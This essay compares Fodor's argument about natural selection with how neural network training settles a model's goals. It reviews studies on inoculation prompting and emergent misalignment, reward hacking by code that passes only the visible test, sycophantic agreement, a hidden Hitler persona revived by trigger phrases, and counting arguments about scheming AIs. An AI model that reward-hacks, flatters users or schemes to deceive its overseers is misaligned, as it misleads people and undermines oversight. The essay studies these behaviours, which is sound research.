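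Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on short maths problems whose answers were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. The model carried both habits over to unrelated conversations. The researchers then trained it on the same answers with "You always speak in Spanish" at the start of each example. When tested without that sentence, the model almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. When the training instruction was about capitals instead, the model wrote Spanish in ordinary letters.

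Fodor complained that selection cannot vary one trait while holding the rest fixed, as an experimenter can. In this experiment the two traits always appeared together in the answers, but one added sentence determined which of them the model kept. The separation was imperfect, because inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish also made it learn capitals less well. This didn't happen when the researchers repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B.

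Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the trait less surprising. A language model gives each word a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. When the loss is −log p, where p is the right word's probability, the slope of the loss with respect to that word's score is p − 1. If the right word is Spanish and the model gives it a probability of 0.1, the slope is −0.9, so training pushes the model strongly towards Spanish. If an instruction to speak Spanish has already raised the probability to 0.95, the slope is only −0.05, so training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general.

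The instruction's effect depends on its meaning. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave in ways unrelated to code, which is known as *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues greatly reduced this effect by adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, though the models still wrote insecure code. Telling the model that its code often contains subtle errors also worked, but a similar instruction that mentioned writing code and left out the errors did not. Training on examples in which the assistant expressed unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, had also caused emergent misalignment, and the "malicious" instruction worked there too.

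Wichers and colleagues describe the technique as changing the instructions to fit the training signal, whereas developers normally change the signal to fit the task. In one experiment they fine-tuned a model only on programs written to pass the one test in the problem and fail on other inputs. Earning a good score without doing the task is called *reward hacking*. With two of the four instructions that asked for such programs, the model wrote more correct solutions after fine-tuning than before.

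Another of their experiments contains a tie like the one in CoinRun. A user proposes an answer to a problem about greatest common divisors, and the model learns to praise the user, agree and work through the solution. In training the user is always right, so "agree with the user" and "agree with the user when the user is right" lead to the same response. After ordinary fine-tuning the model often agreed with wrong answers. Telling the model during training that the user was correct made it do this less with most of the instructions tried, usually with a small loss of accuracy on the problems.

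But the effect depended heavily on the wording. "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, and changing "Behave" to "Respond" made it much less effective, although the researchers had the same purpose both times. How strongly an instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before fine-tuning was a better guide to how well it worked. The two were correlated in four of the five cases they examined, with coefficients between 0.57 and 0.90. In the fifth, the model didn't follow the instructions before training, so the researchers couldn't use this measure to choose an instruction.

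In November 2025 Anthropic published a study that applied the idea to reinforcement learning. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the study and reports that models that learned to reward-hack in Anthropic's training environments also became misaligned in other ways. When the instructions during training presented the hacking as acceptable, this wider misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. The rewarded behaviour was similar in both cases, but how it generalised depended on how the instructions described it. Anthropic's researchers think that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, and that permission to cheat interrupts the association. The company says it has begun using the technique to train its Claude models.

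Permission was not enough by itself, however. In another version, the researchers took finished episodes of hacking, rewrote the instructions to allow the hacking, and fine-tuned a model on the edited episodes. That model still became misaligned, especially in tasks where it had to act and not just chat. In the successful version, the model had seen the permission while it was producing the behaviour that training then reinforced.

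### What the models learned from the explanations

Dubiński and colleagues then tested whether the unwanted behaviour reappears in other contexts. They trained models on insecure code that users had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class on security. Earlier work had found that this framing prevents emergent misalignment, and GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. When the researchers put a similar educational framing around the same questions, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with either wording. In GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the effect was slight, at 0.3%.

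In a stranger case, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples mixed with 90 questions whose answers matched the biography of Adolf Hitler. The model then gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question came in the same unusual format as the 90. The researchers next trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", which offers an innocent explanation for the answers. Nine of the ten rarely or never called themselves Hitler without the instruction, but did so almost every time with it. The opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in a substantial share of answers.

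The designers meant the sentence to excuse some odd examples, but the models partly learned it as a cue and responded to other sentences that shared a few of its words. A differently worded inoculation suppressed the persona in every run, and only instructions very close to the original revived it. Dubiński and colleagues therefore treat these results as examples of what can happen, not as a pattern to expect.

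Their results also help to explain why Anthropic's version did better, since Anthropic's models learned from their own attempts and reasoned throughout. When GPT-4.1 learned from wrong trivia answers that it had written itself under the instruction, 11.6% of its answers to the standard test questions were misaligned once the instruction returned, compared with 21.6% when another model had written the wrong answers. Adding written reasoning to the training data also helped. In DeepSeek-V3.1, misalignment under the original instruction fell to 3.1%, from 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning, although part of that fall came from the format. Dubiński and colleagues only used fine-tuning on fixed examples, so their results don't show how much hidden misalignment remains after reinforcement learning.

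Developers can also supply the explanation earlier, during *midtraining*, a stage between a model's first training on a large body of text and its later fine-tuning. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that inoculating models at this stage reduced the misalignment that followed fine-tuning on risky advice. It fell from 0.49 to 0.21 on questions like those in training, and from 0.41 to 0.17 on other questions. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on questions like those in training and about as well on the others.

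### Training on written principles

Inoculation uses language to explain away bad examples. A more direct approach is to write down the values a model should have and train it on the document, as Anthropic does with what it calls a constitution for Claude. The hope is that a model that has learned the principles will apply them in cases no training example covers.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with training examples that fit two motives equally well. A model chooses which of five ships to send on a trading run, either by picking the cheapest (a motive the researchers call Coin) or by following a charter of seven rules (Charter). They first trained some copies of the model on invented documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, and others on documents about dispatchers who maximise profit. They then fine-tuned all the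 copies on the same 8,192 examples, in each of which both motives lead to the same choice.

Finally, they tested the models on cases where the two motives lead to different ships. The largest model, GLM-4.5-Air, followed the charter 90% of the time if it had been trained on the Charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time if it had been trained on the Coin documents. Both versions had the same fine-tuning examples, so the difference came from the documents.

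Then the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. After this change, the Charter model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the Coin model chose profit 46% of the time. The 164 examples contained fewer than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 190 million in midtraining. When all the examples were ambiguous, the Charter model had kept to the charter even as that became more expensive. After the replacement, it gave up the charter much more readily as the extra cost rose.

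In CoinRun, too, moving the coin in 2% of levels was enough to change most of what the agent did. A few examples that separate two goals can evidently outweigh a great deal of training that doesn't, whether that training uses game levels or statements of principle. This helps developers if the few examples are correct, but mistaken ones, such as cheats that passed a faulty test, can undo the effect of training on principles just as easily.

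Baines and colleagues also tested whether the principles extend to cases the examples leave out. They fine-tuned models on examples that all favoured the charter but demonstrated only five of its seven rules. The models learned those five fully, with or without the documents. On the other two rules, the documents raised GLM-4.5-Air's score from 19% to 53% and the smaller Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. Some of this gain came from demonstrations of the two rules in the documents. When the researchers replaced these demonstrations with descriptions of the same length, the gain shrank in both models.

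The effect also depended on the training method. With another Gemma model, the researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning on ambiguous examples with reinforcement learning on the same task. After fine-tuning, the Charter documents increased charter-following by 34% over a model that had read unrelated text. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was 8%, and both models mostly chose profit. A model allowed to write out its reasoning often used ideas from the charter to narrow down the options, sometimes quoting it word for word, but still chose the profitable ship.

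These experiments use a fictional setting and a short version of the usual training. Baines and colleagues say that companies may do midtraining differently and that the experimental results may not apply to current practice. They also cite earlier studies in which such documents steered later behaviour and some of the effect survived reinforcement learning. So the failures don't prove that training on principles can't work, and the 90% and 92% results show that it can break a tie.

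### Intention or more data

In the experiment by Baines and colleagues, the fine-tuning examples did not favor either of two motives, and the Charter documents, which discussed the reasons for a choice, determined which one the network learned. No breeder can shape an organism this way. The result is the best evidence that designers can settle a network's goal by giving it text that explains their purpose.

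However, the researchers did not themselves want the ships to follow the charter or to make money. They trained one model on each set of documents to see what would happen, and each model's choices followed its documents. A company that wanted the Charter model but trained on the Coin documents by mistake would presumably have got a model that chose profit.

In inoculation prompting, intention and text are even further apart, because the text describes the opposite of what the designers want. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to thousands of bad training examples tends to make the model less malicious once the sentence is removed. The sentence accounts for the bad examples, so the model doesn't have to change as much in other ways to fit them. If stating a purpose fixed a model's goal, the added sentence would make the model malicious.

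A sentence's effect also depends on what the model has already learned about it. Tan and colleagues first trained a model to answer in capitals when told that it was Alice and in Spanish when told that it was Bob. After that training, "You are Bob" inoculated the model against Spanish about as well as the plain instruction did. Before the training, the name had no such effect. "You are Alice" worked less well against capitals, although the researchers had set up both names in the same way and for the same purpose.

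This fits the argument from equal loss. An instruction is part of the input x, so adding one changes the training set, but the loss still depends only on what the model does with the inputs in that set. Inoculation leaves more of the model's behaviour undetermined than ordinary fine-tuning does, because if every example contains the instruction, none of them shows the model what to do without it. What the model does without the instruction depends on its earlier training and on how gradient descent changes the model, and the technique succeeds when these happen to favour what the designers want.

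A defender of intentions could reply that intentions were always supposed to work through some means, Granny's through her hands and seed packets and a developer's through data. That is fair, but it changes the claim. The claim is now that developers can choose text and rewards that lead to the goal they want if they know enough about how a network responds to them. Whether they know enough is an empirical question, and the difference between "Behave" and "Respond" suggests that they often don't.

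Developers can make up for some of this ignorance by correcting the network afterwards, but only if they notice that something is wrong. Baines and colleagues questioned the Charter model before and after training it on the 2% of conflicting examples. Both versions answered questions about the rules about equally well and were similarly likely to state a preference for following rules over making a profit. The researchers could tell that one version had mostly stopped following the charter only from cases in which following it and seeking profit would lead to different ships.

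## The view that a bias towards simple solutions settles the goal

In the model with the coin and the wall, infinitely many pairs of weights fit the training examples perfectly, but gradient descent from a given starting point always ended at the same pair. Some people think training settles goals in general this way. On their view, the data rule out most goals, and the inductive biases of training determine which of the remaining ones a network learns. They usually have in mind a bias towards simple solutions. "Emeralds are green" is simpler than "emeralds are green until a certain date and blue afterwards", so they would expect a network that had seen only green emeralds to learn the first.

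This view accepts the argument from equal loss, but adds that training need not be equally likely to produce two solutions with the same loss. Similarly, two people who enter the same lottery have different chances of winning if one buys a thousand tickets and the other buys one.

### Counting the goals that fit

Some arguments about AI risk start from the number of goals that would lead an AI to perform well in training. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, sets out a well-known one in his report *Scheming AIs*. He uses *schemer* to mean an AI that behaves well during training because this will help it gain power and pursue some other goal later. A huge variety of goals could give an AI that reason to behave well, whereas an AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. There are therefore "more" schemers among the possible AIs that earn a high reward, and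 other things being equal, we should expect training to produce one.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks never learn anything useful. One of their examples is a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible sums and 19,999 possible answers to each, so the number of rules that get all 992 right has about 430 million digits. Nearly all of these rules get most other sums wrong. If counting rules were a good way to predict what a network learns, this one would almost certainly have got most new sums wrong, but it generalised to them.

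Networks can represent bad rules. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who added a term to the loss that rewarded networks for doing badly on a separate set of examples. The resulting "poisoned" networks were nearly perfect on the training examples and no better than chance on new ones. Their parameters were usually close to those of the good networks that ordinary training finds. In one case, ordinary training passed many such bad solutions and ended at a network that got 98.5% of new examples right.

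Belrose and Pope think that counting arguments rely on a misuse of the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give every outcome the same probability if we have no reason to favour any of them. The rule works for the six faces of a die because manufacturers make dice to land evenly, but not for the angles at which a die could come to rest, since dice almost never land on a corner.

The principle can also give several answers to one question. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a straight line across the circle at random. How likely is the line to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer is 1/3 if they choose the line's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if they choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through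 it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if they choose the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. The question has no answer until somebody says how to draw the line, and the post argues that questions about a "random" goal likewise have no answer until somebody says how the goal is chosen.

SE Gyges, in *Counting Arguments and AI*, compares these arguments with a creationist argument that so few possible proteins work that nature could not have found them by chance. Working proteins may well be that rare, but evolution doesn't draw evenly from all possible proteins.

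Carlsmith told Belrose and Pope that he finds a looser version of his argument more convincing. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up as a schemer, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have reason to think that training avoids them. He admits that this is "not especially principled", but he defends it with an example. Suppose all we know is that Bob ate out on Saturday in a town with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. We can reasonably guess that he ate Chinese food. Then we learn that he played golf last week, although the town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting would have led us to guess wrongly that he went to the cinema, but we should still guess that he ate at a Chinese restaurant. Seeing him go out of his way for Mexican food would give us a reason to change our minds. Carlsmith would therefore like to know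 which qualities training favours, and whether schemers have less of them.

I think that is the right thing to ask about coextensive goals as well.

The network's success with new sums shows that training favors some of the rules that fit the training data over others. But new examples of the same kind can't distinguish two goals that produce the same behavior on all such examples. The CoinRun agent also did well on new levels, as long as the coin was at the end.

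In the comments on Belrose and Pope's post, one commenter pointed out that moving the coin in a couple of percent of CoinRun's training levels had fixed the agent. Astronomically many strange rules would have matched those levels as well as "get the coin" did, so if only the number of rules mattered, the fix should have failed. The commenter suggested that it worked because the strange rules are more complicated. Another commenter replied that one should weight each goal by how strongly training favours it, and that even then the unwanted goals vastly outweigh the wanted ones. The first commenter asked why that argument wouldn't equally rule out the image classifiers and language assistants that already work.

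Once both sides weight the goals, the weights matter much more than the number of goals. Researchers have estimated such weights in small networks, but only for simple functions, not for anything like a goal.

### How much room each function takes up

Training adjusts a network's parameters, but many settings of the parameters can produce the same behaviour. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) describes this relationship with a *parameter-function map*, which takes each setting θ to the function f_θ that the network computes. If the settings for one function fill much more of the parameter space than the settings for another, a random setting is much more likely to give the first function.

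A network with only two parameters, w and c, can show this. Its input x is either 0 or 1, and it answers "yes" if w × x + c is above zero and "no" otherwise. Its answer to 0 therefore depends on whether c is positive, and its answer to 1 on whether w + c is. If we pick w and c evenly at random between −1 and 1, the four possible functions have these shares:

| Function | Condition | Share of settings |
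|---|---|---|
| Always yes | c and w + c both positive | 3/8 |
| Always no | c and w + c both negative | 3/8 |
| Yes only when x is 1 | c negative, w + c positive | 1/8 |
| Yes only when x is 0 | c positive, w + c negative | 1/8 |

Suppose there is one training example, in which x is 1 and the right answer is yes. Two functions fit it, "always yes" and "yes only when x is 1". Someone who picked settings at random until one fitted would get "always yes" three times out of four.

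Valle Pérez and colleagues used a network with seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and a single yes-or-no output. The inputs can form 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They set the parameters at random up to ten billion times and counted how often each function appeared. They then extended the curve that fitted their counts and estimated that the most likely function is about 10³⁹ times as likely as the least likely. They could not check the probabilities of the least likely functions directly by sampling.

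To measure complexity, they wrote a function's 128 outputs as a string of zeros and ones and calculated how far a standard method could compress it. All the common functions had low complexity. This agrees with a bound from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability of getting function f from random parameters, K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b are numbers that depend on the network but not on f. The bound implies that a very complicated function can't be common, but because it is only an upper limit, a simple function can still be rare. The bound also fits how RNA sequences fold into shapes, so biology may have a simplicity bias too.

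Complicated functions do far outnumber simple ones, as the counting argument assumes. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K, so there are about a thousand times as many at K = 20 as at K = 10. But Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam’s razor*, found that in a typical network, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^−K. Each function at K = 20 is therefore about a thousand times less likely than each one at K = 10. This cancels the difference in numbers, so the network is about equally likely to produce a function at either level.

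To test whether the bias was responsible for good generalisation, they then weakened it by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range, which makes complicated functions more likely in networks whose units use a function called tanh. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 input combinations and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set, and a learner that picked among them with equal probability did no better than chance. When the target was simple, networks with the usual bias did much better than those with the weakened bias. Even with the weakened bias, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function, but this was not enough to offset the number of complicated ones.

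When the target was very complicated, every learner did badly. A bias towards simplicity helps only if the right answer is simple, and Mingard and colleagues think it often is in the problems people give to networks. Even with this bias, each network reached many different functions when they trained it from 1,000 random starting points.

These results explain well why a network is unlikely to learn a rule with millions of arbitrary exceptions. They are less useful for explaining why it would learn "get the coin" rather than "go right", since both are simple.

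### The optimiser's path

Real training starts from one set of parameters and repeatedly adjusts it, rather than picking parameters at random until some fit. The rule that turns gradients into adjustments is called the *optimiser*. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), by some of the same researchers, tests how much difference this makes with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an optimiser that calculates each step from a random batch of examples. For several standard networks and datasets, the researchers estimated how often SGD reached each function and how often random picking would have. The two probabilities were closely correlated, so they concluded that SGD is not the main source of these networks' inductive bias.

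The match isn't exact even in the network with two parameters. Since x is 1 in its only training example, gradient descent raises w and c by equal amounts until the answer is yes. If gradient descent starts from a random setting and stops as soon as it fits the example, it ends at "always yes" five times out of eight, compared with six out of eight for random picking. If training uses the −log p loss and continues after fitting the example, w and c keep rising until c is positive, so it always ends at "always yes".

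Mingard and colleagues set out to explain why large networks generalise at all, but they accept that the optimiser adds biases of its own, and they think these probably account for much of the recent progress in models like GPT-4. Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that researchers have judged optimisers too much by their speed, when the choice of optimiser also affects what kind of solution a network learns. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compares SGD with a method based on L-BFGS, which also uses information about the loss's curvature. SGD reached flatter regions, where small changes to the parameters affect the loss less, and its solutions generalised better. The other method's solutions were sharper and more isolated.

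A small example shows how an optimiser chooses between solutions that fit the training data equally well. In the coin and wall case, let a be the coin's position in yards and b the wall's position in feet. The two are always together in training, so b is always 3a. The model's output is w₁ × a + w₂ × b, and the right answer is a. During training, the output equals (w₁ + 3w₂) × a, so any weights with w₁ + 3w₂ = 1 fit perfectly.

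One training example shows what happens, because the others push the weights in the same direction. Let a be 1 and b be 3. The error is e = w₁ + 3w₂ − 1 and the loss is e². Its slope is 2e for w₁ and 6e for w₂, so gradient descent always changes the second weight three times as much as the first. If both weights start at 0, the error is −1, and a step size of 0.01 takes them to 0.02 and 0.06. The output is now 0.2. The next step takes the weights to 0.036 and 0.108 and the output to 0.36. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining error and keeps the second weight at three times the first, so the weights approach 0.1 and 0.3.

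Another optimiser might use only the sign of each slope and change every weight by the same amount. Starting from 0, both weights would reach 0.25 after 25 steps of 0.01. Adam, a widely used optimiser, would reach nearly the same values, because it divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients. If the weights start at 1 and 0 instead, the error is already zero, so gradient descent doesn't change them.

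To separate the coin from the wall, put the coin at 1 yard and the wall at 0:

| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Training loss | Output for a = 1, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Equal-sized steps from (0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Gradient descent from (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each run has a definite result, but the character stops at the coin only in the last. The result also depends on the units. If both positions had been recorded in yards, gradient descent from 0 would have given ½ and ½, as in the earlier version of this model. When b is k times a, gradient descent from 0 gives the coin a weight of 1/(1 + k²). With the coin's position in yards and the wall's in inches, k is 36 and the coin's weight falls below 0.001. The loss formula does not determine the units, the optimiser or the starting point.

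*Same Error, Different Function* (2026), a paper on financial forecasting, notes that much of the research comparing optimisers focuses on cases where the choice of optimiser changes the test error. Such comparisons would miss the differences in the table, because all three models would score perfectly on any test where the coin and the wall stayed together.

### Whether these biases are the laws Fodor wanted

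Fodor wanted laws because laws cover cases that never happen. The formula 1/(1 + k²) covers such cases too, since it gives the result of training with the wall's position measured in inches even if nobody ever runs that training. Because the formula follows from the mathematics of gradient descent, it is at least as reliable as a law of nature.

Fodor doubted that there were laws of selection because what a trait does for an animal depends on nearly everything else. General claims about training depend on circumstances in a similar way. "Training favours the feature with the larger numbers" holds for gradient descent from (0, 0) but not from (1, 0). "Training favours simple functions" is a better candidate for a law, but how far it is true depends on the type of unit and the range of starting parameters.

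Writing all these conditions into the law would avoid the exceptions. This is possible for a network because its code already specifies them, whereas nobody could list everything that affects a frog's chances of surviving and reproducing. The resulting law might apply to only one training run, and Fodor could say that it is more like his explanation of Waterloo than like a law of physics. But he thought we couldn't use historical explanations to work out what would have happened in other circumstances, and engineers can find that out by changing one line of the code and retraining the network.

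A more important difference is that Fodor was looking for a law under which one trait beats another. In the model with the coin and the wall, neither solution beats the other, because all the perfect fits have the same loss. The biases explain which solution training reaches. They can therefore settle what the finished network will do without showing that training selected it for following the coin or for following the wall.

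### Simple in which language?

How simple a rule is depends on the language used to describe it. Goodman defined "grue" to mean green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise, and "bleen" to mean the same with the colors swapped. English speakers need to mention the date to define "grue" but not "green". Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would instead need the date to define "green", as grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. In that person's language, "all emeralds are grue" is a shorter rule than "all emeralds are green". A preference for short rules therefore leads speakers of the two languages to different predictions about emeralds not examined before the date.

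Even in a model with two weights, the simplest solution depends on how simplicity is measured. Among the perfect fits in the example with yards and feet, weights of 0.1 and 0.3 have the smallest sum of squares, while 0.25 and 0.25 keep the largest weight as small as possible. The weights with the smallest total size are 0 and ⅓, which ignore the coin. Counting nonzero weights gives a tie between that solution and the intended one, 1 and 0.

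Valle Pérez and colleagues had a similar problem measuring the complexity of functions. They say there is nothing fundamental about the measure they chose, and the others they tried were correlated with it but differed in which regularities they detected. Belrose and Pope say one can call a hypothesis simple if it has a short description in a language that gives likely hypotheses short descriptions. But then "simple solutions are likely" is true by definition, and we can't use our ordinary sense of what is simple to predict what a network will learn.

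Defenders of the view can reply that the architecture fixes the language. Once we choose a network and a range of starting parameters, every function has a definite probability P(f), and we can use −log₂ P(f) as its length in bits. In the network with two parameters, "always yes" is about 1.4 bits long and "yes only when x is 1" is 3 bits long. A commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* answers Bertrand's paradox in much the same way, arguing that each kind of AI takes up a definite amount of a real network's parameter space, even if we don't know how much.

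The post's author agreed that this was a more reasonable place to start, but replied that we also need to know how training selects from the space. Most sets of DNA that would produce something at least as intelligent as a mouse would probably produce something without legs, yet a selection process produced intelligent animals with legs without much difficulty.

The reply about architecture is a good answer to the claim that there is no fact about which rule is simpler for a given network. But people also decide what the network's inputs and outputs stand for. Suppose x is 1 for emeralds examined before Goodman's date and 0 for the rest, and "yes" means "green". Every emerald in training has an x of 1 and the answer yes. "Always yes" is three times as likely as its rival, and it predicts that later emeralds will be green. Now suppose "yes" means "grue" instead. The training data contain the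 same numbers, and "always yes" is still three times as likely, but it now predicts that later emeralds will be blue.

One can fairly object that nobody would build the second system. A camera alone can detect green, but labelling something grue also requires a calendar. The physics of sensors gives us a reason to prefer some encodings, which may be enough to dismiss grue. It doesn't help us choose between yards and feet, since both are ordinary units and each leads to a different model.

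### When the simplest goal is the wrong one

Even if everyone agreed on a measure of simplicity, the simplest goal that fits the data might not be the one the designers wanted. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, the networks with the usual bias most often learned a function simpler than the target. Something similar may have happened in CoinRun, where going right may well be a simpler goal than going for the coin, because an agent can do it without being able to recognise a coin. When the researchers moved the coin in 2% of levels, going right no longer fit, and going for the coin may have been the simplest goal left. If so, whether the same bias produced the right goal depended on the training levels.

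Some people argue from simplicity that training will produce schemers. Almost any goal would give a schemer a reason to behave well in training, so its goal could be very simple, whereas an AI that is helpful for its own sake needs a more complicated one. Belrose and Pope answer that, by the same reasoning, networks would memorise their training examples and give a constant answer to everything else, since a constant is very simple. Carlsmith replies that fitting the examples and then switching to a constant doesn't seem simple at all. But he also thinks the simplicity argument for schemers is weak, because the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably matters more than the simplicity of the goal.

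Belrose and Pope think that the known biases count against scheming. Networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, and a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it could escape. This is a reason to doubt that a network will learn to scheme, but not that it will learn a bad goal like "go right", which calls for the same behaviour on every screen.

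*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* recommends suspicion of simple solutions to hard problems. A problem that took evolution millions of years to solve and has puzzled engineers for decades is unlikely to have a trivial solution, and one that seems to work probably relies on superficial features of the training examples. The researchers suggest using a very small network to look for such shortcuts. If it can solve a task that should be too hard for it, the data probably contain one. For example, if a network too small to recognise coins could finish every CoinRun level, an engineer would have good reason to move some of the coins.

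## The view that neither process has the gap

Inductive biases can explain which solution training reaches, but there still seemed to be no fact about what training selected it for. Elliott Sober, a philosopher of biology at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thinks there can be such a fact even when two traits always occur together. He was writing about natural selection, but his argument also applies to training. If it is sound, neither process has the gap that Fodor described.

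### Hearts that pump and thump

Sober (2008) replied to Fodor's paper in the same issue of *Mind & Language*. In *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, he says that Fodor skipped over the simple point that "selection for" is a causal notion. There is selection *for* a trait in a population if and only if having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better there. There is selection *of* a trait if the organisms that have it are fitter on average than those that don't, whatever the reason.

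Sober (2010), in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws*, applies these definitions to a population in which some animals have hearts and others do not. Every heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, so the animals that pump are exactly the animals that thump. Some generations later, all the animals have hearts. There was selection of both traits, because animals with them left more offspring than animals without them. But if the animals did better because their blood circulated, and the noise made no difference, there was selection for pumping and none for thumping. Somebody who only counted survivors could not tell which trait was responsible, because the two always occur together, but there would still be a fact about which one was.

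Biologists drew this distinction long before Fodor wrote. When a single gene affects two traits, which they call *pleiotropy*, selection for one trait will spread the other even if the other is useless or mildly harmful. In *Against Fodor*, Ventura imagines fruit flies with a gene that darkens the body and also makes them move erratically. If predators overlook dark flies against dark leaves, erratic movement will spread along with dark bodies, although it does nothing to protect the flies.

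An experiment can separate traits that always occur together in nature. A biologist could muffle animals' hearts and see whether the animals suffer, then stop the hearts from pumping while letting them thump. If two genes always occur together, a biologist can disable, or "knock out", one, then the other, then both. The third test is needed because one gene may be a backup for the other. If animals do well when only one gene is disabled but die when both are, the first two tests alone would wrongly suggest that neither gene mattered. It would then be a mistake to insist that only one of the two was the cause, but there would still be a definite fact about what the pair does.

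Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini accept such experiments elsewhere. If whisky with ice makes you drunk, they say, you can find out which ingredient was responsible by trying each without the other. Sober replies that they can't accept this method for whisky and reject it for hearts, because a claim about selection for a trait is a claim about what causes what.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad extends the point to learning from rewards. A trainer who rewards an animal for choosing a green triangle can't tell whether it is going by the colour, the shape or both until she offers it green squares and red triangles. Harnad (2009), in *On Fodor on Darwin on Evolution*, calls separating such variables "perfectly normal science" for learning and evolution alike. He is right, but the trainer's test shows what the animal learned to respond to, while the biologist's shows which trait helped its bearers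 reproduce, and that difference matters for neural networks.

### Whether causes need laws

Fodor thought that only a mind or a law could make it true that selection was for one of two coextensive traits rather than the other. But he accepted that mud may have caused Napoleon to lose the battle of Waterloo, although there are no laws about mud and battles. Sober asks why the heart's pumping can't also have caused survival without a law about pumping. He takes no position on whether every cause requires a law of some kind. But if mud can be a cause without a law about mud, the lack of laws of selection is no reason to deny that pumping was a cause.

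Fodor answered that historical explanations don't tell us what would have happened in other circumstances. That is hard to believe of ordinary causal claims. If a woman fell because she slipped on a banana skin, then presumably she would not have fallen if she hadn't slipped. There are exceptions, as when somebody was about to push her anyway, but Sober thinks we should handle these by stating the counterfactual more carefully rather than giving it up.

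Sober also thinks that there are laws of selection, or something close to them. Fodor denied this because he thought the usefulness of a trait depends on almost everything else. Sober replies that the gravitational force on the Earth also depends on the Sun, the Moon and everything else, and there is still a law of gravity. The update to *What Darwin Got Wrong* objects that the law of gravity mentions only masses and distances, not the Sun or the Moon in particular, while a law of selection would have to mention every kind of creature and environment. More than ten thousand species are said to live in New York's Central Park alone.

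This objection is fair against a law covering every trait at once, but a generalisation about one trait can be quite simple. Sober's example is a model of sex ratios that the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. It assumes that each offspring has one mother and one father, that mating is random, and that a son takes as many resources to rear as a daughter.

Suppose a generation has 80 males and 20 females, and they produce 200 young. The average male has 200/80 = 2.5 young, and the average female has 200/20 = 10. A parent that reared four sons can therefore expect 10 grandchildren, while one that reared four daughters can expect 40. With M males, F females and N young, the averages are N/M and N/F, so a daughter produces more young than a son on average when M is greater than F, and fewer when F is greater than M. The advantage disappears when the numbers are equal.

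Fisher's model applies to any creature that meets the three conditions, whether beetle or bird, and it implies what would happen in a population with too many females even if no such population ever exists. That is what Fodor wanted from a law. But the model is mathematics, like the formula for the coin's weight after gradient descent, and some people would say that a law has to be an empirical discovery. Sober thinks this is mostly a question of terminology. Either mathematical truths count as laws, and there are laws of selection, or they don't, and Fodor was wrong to think that only laws and minds can support counterfactuals.

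Sober concedes that he can say little of substance about what *all* cases of selection for a trait have in common. He compares evolutionary theory to physics, which has separate laws for gravitational and electrical force, and general laws about how forces of any kind move things. Biologists have separate models of what creates selection for an even sex ratio and what creates selection for altruism, and a common set of models for how selection then changes a population.

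Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini answer that mathematical models only work out the consequences of idealised assumptions and do not reveal causes. They are right that Fisher's equations cannot show that a real population mates at random, which has to be established by observation. But if it does, and males outnumber females, the scarcity of females causes daughters to have more offspring on average than sons.

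### What the theory leaves out

In the update, Fodor and Piattelli-Palmarini grant that there are such facts about causes, but they still hold that the *theory* of natural selection cannot determine which of the two traits affects fitness. A scientist can take an organism apart, run an experiment or ask the maker of an artifact. They argue that natural selection can do none of this. According to the theory, selection responds only to correlations between traits and fitness, and these are the same for both traits.

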